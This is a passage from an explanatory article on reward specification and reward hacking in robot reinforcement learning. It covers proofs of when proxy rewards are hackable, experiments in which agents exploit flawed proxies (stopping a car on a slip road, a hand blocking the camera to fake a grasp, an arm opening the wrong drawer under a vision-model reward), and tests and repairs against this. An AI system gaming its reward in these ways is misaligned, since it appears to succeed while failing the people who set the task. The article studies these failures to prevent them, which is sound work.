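Eureka optimises at two levels. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise a generated reward, and an outer search looks for rewards that produce policies with higher fitness scores. This lets a designer combine specific and general criteria, because the generated reward can be as detailed as the robot needs to learn, while the fitness score used to choose between rewards can be a short description of the outcome. For example, if the fitness score counts stacked bricks, the search will discard a reward that leads the robot to hold a brick forever.

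That safeguard is only as good as the fitness score, which the search is now trying to maximise. Eureka's scores came with the benchmarks, and for the 20 two-handed tasks they recorded only success or failure. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a score may not match what people want, and one of their experiments illustrates this. They replaced the automatic feedback for a running humanoid with written comments from a person, and showed 20 other people videos of the result and of the best runner from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human comments, which was slower but had a steadier gait.

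More recent systems give this job to a language model too. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) describes a method called CARD, in which the language model judges whether the resulting behaviour matches the goal. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) tests an updated version of Eureka in which GPT-6 Astra builds the simulated task and its evaluator, writes the rewards and compares the results. Yoo and colleagues' second model can also invent related tasks, each with its own test of success.

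Having a language model write both the reward and the evaluator saves a designer from writing a fitness function for every task, but it removes an independent check. If the model misunderstands an instruction, it may make the same mistake in both, and a robot could then score well on both without doing what the person asked. Someone who knows what the task was for would still have to look at what the robot did.

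## A house-cleaning robot: proofs about which simplified rewards can be gamed

Watching a trained robot can reveal that it has gamed its reward, but a mathematical proof could show before training whether the reward can be gamed. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a designer can replace the true reward with a simpler proxy and be sure that raising the proxy score never lowers the true reward.

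The paper's example is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its total reward is the sum of fixed rewards for the rooms it cleans. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, who simplifies this to 1 for each room. The table also includes a case where the kitchen is worth 3.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | True value if the kitchen is worth 2 | True value if the kitchen is worth 3 |
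|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the kitchen is worth 2, the simplification is safe because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and any single room at most 2, so a higher score always means a better result. If the kitchen is worth 3, a robot that switches from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises its score from 1 to 2 but lowers the true value from 3 to 2.5.

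The general definition follows the same pattern. Let J be a policy's expected total under the true reward and Ĵ its expected total under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so an unhackable proxy can still assign equal value to two policies when one is better under the true reward.

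Leaving a room out of the reward can also be safe or unsafe. If all three rooms are worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy score from 0 to 1 and lowers the true value from 2 to 1. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for safe omissions, so a designer has to compare every pair of combinations of rooms. With ten rooms there are 1,024 combinations and 523,776 pairs.

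### Why randomness breaks the safe example

The safe example assumes that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Many learning algorithms train policies that choose partly at random, and with such policies even the safe proxy fails. For example, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a true value of 2 and a score of 1. A robot that always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one time in ten has a lower true value, 1.15, but a higher score, 1.1.

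Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the normal case. Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means at least one policy and every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Potential-based shaping, for example, produces a reward with an identical ranking. The proof requires finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, but it allows any rules for how actions change the situation.

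The cleaning robot shows why exceptions are so rare:

1. Describe a policy by the probabilities a, b and k of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen. Its true value is a + 1.5b + 2k, and its score is a + b + k.
2. All policies with the same true value lie on a flat plane, and so do all policies with the same score.
3. The two formulas have different proportions, so the planes tilt differently and cross. Around the crossing they divide the nearby policies into four wedges.
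4. In one of those wedges, the score is higher and the true value is lower.

The planes coincide only if one set of weights is a multiple of the other. A positive multiple leaves the ranking unchanged, while a negative one reverses it, which makes the reward as hackable as possible.

For longer tasks, the proof replaces the three probabilities with visit counts. A visit count is the expected number of times a policy takes a particular action in a particular situation, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation, so policies with equal value still lie on a flat surface.

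Limiting the robot to good policies does not prevent gaming. Suppose it must clean each room with a probability of at least 0.95. It could raise its probability of cleaning the attic from 0.96 to 0.99 and lower its probability of cleaning the kitchen from 0.98 to 0.96. Its score would rise by 0.01 and its true value would fall by 0.01. Limiting the robot to nearly deterministic policies does not prevent gaming either.

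That loss is tiny, though, and cleaning all three rooms is the best policy under both rewards. A perfect optimiser would therefore do no harm here, even though the rewards are hackable. But if the robot only has time for either the kitchen or the two other rooms, and the kitchen is worth 3, the best policy under the proxy is no longer the best under the true reward.

### Choosing from a finite set

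The result changes if there are finitely many policies, as when an engineer chooses between ten finished controllers. Skalse and colleagues proved that in that case every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same score.

The proof changes the true reward gradually and stops at the first tie. Suppose the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the kitchen's value rises from 2. At 2.5, the kitchen alone ties with the attic and bedroom together, and every other comparison is unchanged. That reward is unhackable with respect to the original. Any further increase would rank the kitchen above the other two rooms together, reversing their original order.

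*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. The counts for two policies always do, and a proxy can then only rank the policies correctly, tie them or reverse them. A tie makes the proxy constant, so no interesting safe proxy is left.

The corrected theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but this is still of limited help to designers because the proxy may be no shorter than the true reward, as with the values 1, 1.5 and 2.5. Skalse and colleagues also studied proxies that remove some of the true reward's distinctions between policies and add none. In one environment with two situations and four deterministic policies, giving any three policies the same value forced the fourth to have it too, so the proxy left nothing to optimise.

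*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies: the proxy's own best policy and a reference policy. This narrow guarantee is still useful because it means that fully optimising the repaired proxy cannot produce a policy worse than the reference. Policies reached before optimisation is complete could still be worse.

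### How much the definition demands

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, however small the loss and however unlikely the robot is to find those policies.

The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low score and a high true value. An optimiser would rarely come across such behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They are more concerned about simple behaviour of this kind, because a robot might learn it early and then abandon it for something that scores higher but is worse.

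They suggest ignoring differences below some threshold, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their theorem therefore shows that almost no proxy can be certified completely safe, but it doesn't estimate how often robots will misbehave.

### When the reward omits something people value

A model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, comes closer to predicting actual harm. A person values several features of the world, but the robot's proxy includes only some of them. The model makes four main assumptions:

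- More of any feature is better for the person, and more of any included feature raises the proxy.
- Resources are limited, and more of any feature uses up more of them.
- Each feature has a lowest possible level.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it reaches or approaches the highest possible score.

If the process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lowest level. If one were still above that level, the robot could lower it a little more, use the freed resources to increase an included feature, and raise its score.

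Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two goods, which could be clean rooms (x) and quiet (y) in a house with a robot. The true value is x + y, neither good can fall below 0, and the resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each additional unit of a good costs twice as much as the one before. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the house starts with 3 of each and the robot's proxy is x alone. If the robot uses up spare resources before it reduces y, it passes through these stages:

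| Stage | Clean rooms (proxy) | Quiet | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No spare resources left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Trading quiet for cleaning | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Highest possible score | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy works well at first, bringing the house close to its best state. The robot then gives up 3 units of quiet for 0.67 units of cleaning.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved conditions under which such losses can become arbitrarily large. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and an omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. In Neth's example, if quiet could fall to −10, the robot would let it fall that far to gain another 0.07 units of cleaning, and the true value would be about −5.7.

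Neth objects that real lower limits may be higher than the theorem requires. If the house starts with 2 of each good, fully optimising the bad proxy raises the true value from 4 to 4.25, so the owner gains. The theorem also does not cover cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can fail in those too.

Neth proposes a simpler condition under which fully optimising the proxy must leave people worse off. The condition is that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. The house that starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition, but the one that starts at 2 and 2 does not. This condition seems more useful to a designer, who can ask whether losing an omitted feature entirely would be worse than having no robot.

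Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could leave omitted features unchanged, which in the example would stop it at 3.58 and 3, or people could keep updating the proxy as conditions change. Under some further assumptions, combining the two leads to the best possible state in their model. But Neth points out that people usually omit features because they are hard to measure, and both remedies require someone to keep track of those features.

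A robot can sometimes detect that its list of features is incomplete. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries cups. A person keeps pushing the arm down to keep the cups close to the table, but none of the objectives the robot considers includes distance to the table. Most methods would still pick the objective that best fits the pushes. The paper's method also estimates how well any of the objectives explains the pushes, and the robot learns less from them if none explains them well. The method can fail if the robot mistakes a missing feature for clumsiness in the person's movements.

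### Stronger agents and misspecified rewards

Experiments can show whether better optimisation makes a flawed reward more harmful. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulated environments. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment, and measured both the proxy and the true reward.

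| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic policy | Too little weight on health | No |
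| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Atari game Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Atari game Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of game score | No |
| Blood glucose control | Health risk instead of financial cost | Yes, gradually |

The clearest case is a controlled car that has to join a motorway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road. Stopping raises the average speed, which is the proxy, and the proxy doesn't count the journey time of the people in the stopped car. Suppose the nine cars already on the motorway do 30 metres per second if the car stays stopped, and all ten do 25 if it merges. Stopping then gives an average of 27 instead of 25.

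In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of them it fell abruptly, so results from smaller agents would have given little warning. The proxies weren't obviously bad, since in most cases their scores correlated positively with the true reward even after training.

Only one of the four proxies with a wrong weight caused a drop, while four of the five that measured something different or only part of the traffic did. This suggests that measuring the wrong quantity is more dangerous than using the wrong weight, but nine hand-picked proxies cannot establish a rate. The Riverraid proxy for smooth movement also did harm when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer instead of enlarging it.

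The glucose case depends on an unusual choice of true reward. The larger networks reduced patients' risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, though many patients would call it a success. None of the environments contained an ordinary robot; the car was the closest to one.

### Small errors in a learned reward

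A designer who trains a network to score behaviour can measure its error on test examples. But a low average error is weak protection against gaming, because an optimiser searches for the behaviour with the highest score, and that score may be wrong.

Suppose a network scores 1,000 behaviours. It scores 999 of them exactly right, and their true values range from 0 to 0.9. It gives the last one, which is worthless, a score of 1. Its average error is 0.001, yet a perfect optimiser will choose the worthless behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a case with two possible outputs in which training on a learned reward lowers the rate of acceptable outputs, although the reward looked predictive beforehand. This happens because people happened to give higher ratings to outputs with a feature that does not make them acceptable.

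How quickly a proxy reward fails under selection depends on extreme values and extreme errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses results for a proxy that equals the true value plus an error. If exceptionally good behaviour is common enough relative to exceptionally large errors, selecting the highest scorers keeps working. If very large errors are more common, most top scorers rank highly because of error, and harder selection becomes useless or harmful. The average error is not enough to tell which case applies.

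### Stopping short of the maximum

The same example suggests a defence, which is to have the robot pick at random from the 100 highest-scoring behaviours. It would then choose the worthless one only 1 per cent of the time, and the other 99 are all good. Skalse and colleagues mention a method of this kind, called quantilisation, as one alternative to full optimisation.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer a more general argument for limits. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed reward for outcomes is safe in the hands of a very capable agent only if it contains at least this much information about what people want:

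(1/p) × D

Here p is the chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that it could bring about the most attainable single outcome. D measures the gap between safe performance and what an agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary reward.

For example, suppose the safe level is 0.5 on a scale that goes up to 1, and the arbitrary reward leads to about 0.001, including an allowance for chance variation. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward needs at least 4 million bits, far more than any handwritten cost function contains. If p is one half, the minimum is only 8 bits. The theorem is therefore mainly a concern for agents with an enormous range of possible outcomes, and much less for an arm that can only stack bricks. It also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption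 by grouping similar outcomes, but only in a simplified way.

They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even with very little information about what people want, optimising some proxy does better than following an uninformed policy, as long as a penalty keeps the agent close enough to such a policy. The result holds only if some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof shows that some amount of optimisation is useful, but not how much.

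Neth recommends stopping when the true value starts to fall. In the house example, that would be at 6.58. But somebody has to notice the fall, and Pan and colleagues found this hard to automate. They tried to identify harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. On a measure where guessing gives 50 per cent, each of the three detectors they reported scored below 60 on at least one of five tasks.

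Designers can also limit how far ahead a robot plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues from rewards to simulators. On any set of policies that contains an open set, a simulator that doesn't rank policies exactly as reality does will put at least one pair in the opposite order, unless all the policies have equal value in the simulator or in reality. The paper also gives a limit on how large these reversals can be. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most one percentage point. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, one policy can't be more than 1 point better than another in the simulator and more than 1 point worse in reality. At 100 steps, the limit rises to about 50 points, half of the highest possible total.

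A short horizon can force the designer to write more specific criteria, as with the simulated Atlas humanoid, and each of those criteria could be wrong.

Another approach changes the optimiser's target without weakening the optimiser. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes only that the true reward has a given correlation with the proxy, and trains the agent to do well under the worst reward that fits this assumption. The trained policies did better in the worst case than those from an earlier method, but the approach needs a realistic value for the correlation. Pan and colleagues found that this correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents early in training, so an early estimate could be too optimistic.

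### What follows for specific and general criteria

The hackability theorem applies equally to short and long rewards. A walking reward with two terms or 23 is hackable with respect to the designer's real goal unless it ranks every policy exactly as the designer would. Adding a term can remove a particular exploit, but the reward remains hackable unless the new term makes the ranking exactly right.

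Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the true reward covers everything people care about, a reward for one narrow task will be hackable with respect to the true reward. They therefore suggest using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking that policy before deployment. Neth describes the resulting dilemma, in which a broad measure of value is too complicated to write down but a narrow one may fail under optimisation.

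In the omitted-values model, longer rewards have one advantage, because the robot loses reward when it uses up a feature that the proxy includes. This supports listing more of the results people want, such as undamaged furniture or quiet, but not prescribing a torso height or a rhythm of footsteps, which people rarely value for their own sake. A longer list is still not enough if it is incomplete. In an example by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with four valued features, every proxy that included two of them eventually left people worse off than at the start.

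Limits on a robot's movements can help even though they don't satisfy the theorem. The quadruped that learned to save energy could move its joints only within a set range. That range still allowed infinitely many policies, and therefore some reversed pairs, but it ruled out many of the worst gaits. A designer usually cares more about how large the remaining losses are than about whether any exist.

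These proofs also don't cover whether a robot can learn from its reward. One reward for DeepMind's Lego arm gave credit only when bricks were stacked. If stacking was all the designers wanted, that reward matched their goal and was unhackable, but the arm learned nothing useful from it when it started from ordinary positions.

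## A drawer-opening robot trained on rewards from a vision model

A program that rewards a robot arm only for stacking bricks has to recognise a stack. A simulator has the exact position of every brick, but a real robot usually has only camera images, and it is hard to write a formula that detects success from pixels. Some engineers have tracked coloured pixels in part of the image. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as fragile.

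Roboticists have largely avoided the problem through imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task repeatedly and a network learns to copy the movements, so nobody has to write a cost function. But the number and quality of the demonstrations limit how good the robot can get. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds that improvement can level off on tasks that need precision or many steps. Reinforcement learning can improve the copied policy further, but it needs a score for every attempt. In a recent experiment with a drawer, one training run took 5,040 attempts, which would take a person 42 hours to judge at 30 seconds each.

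Researchers therefore train reward models, networks that score behaviour in place of a handwritten formula. For robots, these are now usually vision-language models, which take a video of the attempt and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer" and return a score. They judge the video directly, whereas reward code written by a language model still depends on measurements from a simulator. This is about as general as a criterion can get, since the designer writes one sentence for each task and the same model scores them all.

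### The hand that blocked the camera

An early version of the method learned from people's choices between short video clips. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then trained a reward model to predict the answers with the formula

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

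where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model gives the two clips. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the model predicts that people will choose clip 1 about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the choices, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot on the current version of the rewards.

A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

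The post also describes a failure in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people judging the clips could not easily tell how far away the hand was. They preferred clips that looked like a grasp, the reward model learned that preference, and the robot learned to appear to grasp the object.

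The researchers had no written formula to correct, so they added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. This solved that particular problem, though OpenAI gives no figures for how often it had occurred.

### RoboReward and Robometer

Newer reward models do not need a person to judge each new task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one that scores a whole attempt from video on a scale of 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the task has changed, a 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means the robot has met every requirement.

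They chose five levels after a test in simulation, where robots learned faster from a model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure. A likely reason is the sparse-reward problem. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), attributes the growing interest in models that score progress to this problem.

Most of the available robot videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues used them to create examples of failure. They cut some videos short and paired others with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot.

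In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built a reward model with more outputs. For each frame, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the task done better. They trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. The progress in each frame of a failed attempt is hard to label, but a program can label the whole attempt as worse than a successful one.

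Liang and colleagues also reported that RoboReward often gave the highest score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake. To prevent this in Robometer, they trained the model to assign no progress when a robot correctly performed a different task from the one in the instruction.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of mistake remained and how it affected a robot in training. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer started partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm failed at its task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

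The arm began with a policy learned from demonstrations, which opened the middle drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and only the wrong one in 14.1 per cent. In each training run, PPO adjusted the policy over 40 rounds of 126 attempts. In some runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate, at the end of the video, of the probability that the task was complete. In others, for comparison, it was the simulator's true result, measured by how far the middle drawer had opened. The simulator also provided the outcome counts, so they did not depend on any reward model.

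Training on Robometer's rewards raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. Both rates rose in all five Robometer runs. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.6, which could be chance. RoboReward had a similar effect to Robometer.

| Reward used in training | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on the real robot | Wrong drawer on the real robot |
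|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The count of wrong-object failures leaves out attempts in which the arm opened both drawers, because those count as successes. When Luo and colleagues counted every attempt in which the arm pulled out the upper drawer, the increase was 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with true completion.

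A real Franka Research 3 arm with a matching cabinet ran the policies from simulation without further training, for 120 trials per row of the table. Wrong-drawer openings nearly tripled after training on Robometer, from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent. That was 14.2 points higher than after training on true completion, though with this number of trials the real gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 points. The trick therefore did not depend on faulty simulated physics, unlike the jumps of Sims's creatures.

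Liang and colleagues recommend using Robometer differently, by combining its progress estimates with a small penalty per step and ending the attempt when the probability of success exceeds 0.6. This did not help. On a large set of recorded drawer attempts, the stopping rule detected success in 89 per cent of wrong-drawer openings but only 73 per cent of real successes. Robots trained on this version of the reward increased their wrong-drawer openings by 11.1 points.

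### Why both usual checks passed

Robometer passed the two checks engineers usually run on a reward model. It separated successes from failures, and the robot's success rate rose during training.

The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, but this fell to 0.539, hardly better than guessing, when the only failures counted were wrong-drawer openings.

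The overall figure hides this because it is an average over all the failures. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer openings and 352 were other failures, mostly attempts that had achieved little. Robometer separated successes from the other failures with an AUROC of .914, so the overall figure is

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer opening above every success, the result would still have been .76.

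This is consistent with a proof by Fluri and colleagues that a low training error does not guarantee a good policy. It also qualifies a finding by Lee and colleagues. In their simulations, a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts correlated strongly with how well robots later learned from it (r = 0.83), and they concluded that accuracy is an effective guide. But they measured learning by the success rate, which also rose in the drawer experiment. A more accurate model may well produce more successes and still let a particular failure become more common.

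Robometer scored low on separating the drawers because the scores it gave videos depended on whether a drawer opened, and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named. Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored below .02 on average, so the type of task mattered. But with "open the top drawer", videos of the middle drawer opening still scored higher (.75) than videos of the top drawer opening (.60).

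### How a wrong outcome grows

It may seem that a robot should give up the wrong drawer as long as the right one scores slightly higher. A standard formula shows why it may not. Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the trained one, and KL is a measure of how different they are. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β allows training to change the policy more. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot raise the total. This requires r − β log(π/π₀) to be the same for every outcome, which gives

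π ∝ π₀ × exp(r/β)

Training multiplies each outcome's old share by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its reward is above the average for all the outcomes it competes with, even if success earns a higher reward.

This example uses the drawer policy's real starting shares but invented rewards and an invented β. Success earns 0.8, opening the wrong drawer earns 0.75, and any other failure earns 0.3, with β = 0.5.

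| Outcome | Starting share | Reward | exp(r/β) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.852 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.632 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.30 | 1.82 | 1.252 | 46% |

Opening either drawer scores well above the average starting reward of 0.45, so both outcomes become more common and the low-scoring failures become rarer. If opening the wrong drawer scored only 0.3, its share would fall to 11 per cent and success would reach 36 per cent.

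With a smaller β, the result depends on which drawer scores higher. The next table keeps the same starting shares and adds a case with the two drawers' rewards swapped.

| β | Right drawer scores higher: success / wrong drawer | Wrong drawer scores higher: success / wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% / 23% | 28% / 26% |
| 0.1 | 66% / 33% | 42% / 56% |
| 0.02 | 94% / 6% | 9% / 91% |

In the middle column, the wrong drawer's share more than doubles before further training eliminates it. In the right-hand column, success rises at first and then collapses. An engineer who stopped at β = 0.5 would see a similar rise in success in both cases.

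Luo and colleagues saw this kind of collapse in a more restricted form of training, where the optimiser could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the policy. In one run using Robometer's scores, the robot went from opening the wrong drawer in 8 of 64 attempts to doing so in 54, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

The formula is only an approximation for the main drawer experiment, because PPO limits the size of each update instead of applying this exact penalty, and because training can create behaviour that the starting policy never produced. From the starting policy's attempts and Robometer's scores, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer openings by 7.2. Over eight training runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2, so the formula got both directions right but underestimated the rise in wrong-drawer openings.

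### A prediction about stacking cubes

Luo and colleagues found their explanation after the fact, so they tested whether it could also predict new results. In a second simulated task, an arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube lay nearby as a decoy. Before training began, they made a prediction for each of three arrangements.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, not its colour, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Comparing scores with the average of all attempts would therefore have been misleading. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions. With a nearly red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged .67 and target stacks .55, so the researchers predicted that the robot would learn to stack the decoy.

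Robometer training raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts in that arrangement, while training on true success eliminated them. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, the same bias towards one position favoured the target. Robometer training then reduced wrong-object stacks from 18 per cent to zero and raised success to 88 per cent.

The third arrangement put the target back in the less favoured position but trained the robot with both nearly red and blue decoys. Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube very low. The researchers predicted fewer mistakes with the nearly red decoy, because the policy made roughly the same choice of position for both colours and the low scores for blue outweighed the higher ones for nearly red. Applying the formula to each colour separately would have predicted more. Wrong-object stacks disappeared, so the researchers were right again.

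Three correct predictions are good evidence for the mechanism, and the swapped cubes are especially convincing because the task, the robot and the reward model stayed the same. But the third case also shows that the analyst has to work out which outcomes the policy can exchange for one another, and the simplest assumption would have led to the wrong prediction.

### Checking the reward before training

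The same rule gives a test that an engineer can run before any training:

1. Run the starting policy once on a set of test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

On the drawer task, Robometer gave openings of the wrong drawer an average score of .61, compared with .64 for successes and .32 for all attempts. It therefore fails the test, even though it ranks the outcomes in the right order.

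The test takes 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video if no simulator is available. Luo and colleagues trained the full policy in nine studies, and the test was correct in all of them. It had predicted an increase in five and not in the other four. They made seven of the nine predictions before training. On videos of the real robot's starting policy, wrong-drawer openings scored .59, compared with an average of .10, so the test would have given a warning there too.

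The reward model can be general, but this test of it only covers a specific list of failures that somebody has thought of. An engineer has to define "wrong object" before counting it, and a robot that learned to block the camera would be counted only as one of the "other failures".

### Putting the other objects back

If a reward model fails the test, training more gently is not enough. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer openings increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so stopping early would mean fewer wrong openings but also fewer successes. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". This made the ranking much worse, because Robometer's scores for videos of the middle drawer rose when the instruction named the top one.

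The repair that worked instead edits the video before Robometer scores it. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object as they were, and renders the images again. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, the edited video shows that drawer as it was at the start, so there is nothing to reward.

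This lowered the average score for wrong-drawer openings from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27. Training on the edited videos raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by 1.9, almost exactly the same changes as training on true completion produced. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, mistaken stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. The real robot opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent after ordinary Robometer training, and its success rate was about the same.

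A control experiment rendered the images a second time without resetting the objects. Robots trained this way still learned the wrong behaviour, so the improvement came from the reset.

The researchers also tested a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. The arm usually nudged another drawer while opening the right one, so 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes broke the rule. Training with the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts. Like many penalties for walking robots, it restricted how the robot could do the task more than the designers wanted.

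The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so an engineer cannot use it directly when training on a real robot, although a policy trained with it can run on one. Someone also has to specify which objects the instruction names. And because the edited video hides everything that happened to the other objects, the robot's reward would not fall if it damaged them. For a task with fragile objects nearby, the designer would need to add a separate penalty for moving them.

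Luo and colleagues also tried a narrower reward, a small classifier trained on 384 simulator-labelled attempts to recognise successful drawer openings. In a second drawer layout, training on this classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer openings, whereas training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer openings by 3.8. Multiplying the two scores gave no clear improvement over the classifier alone. On this task, the classifier worked better than Robometer, which was trained on a million recordings, but the classifier is useless for any other task.

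### What general reward models have achieved

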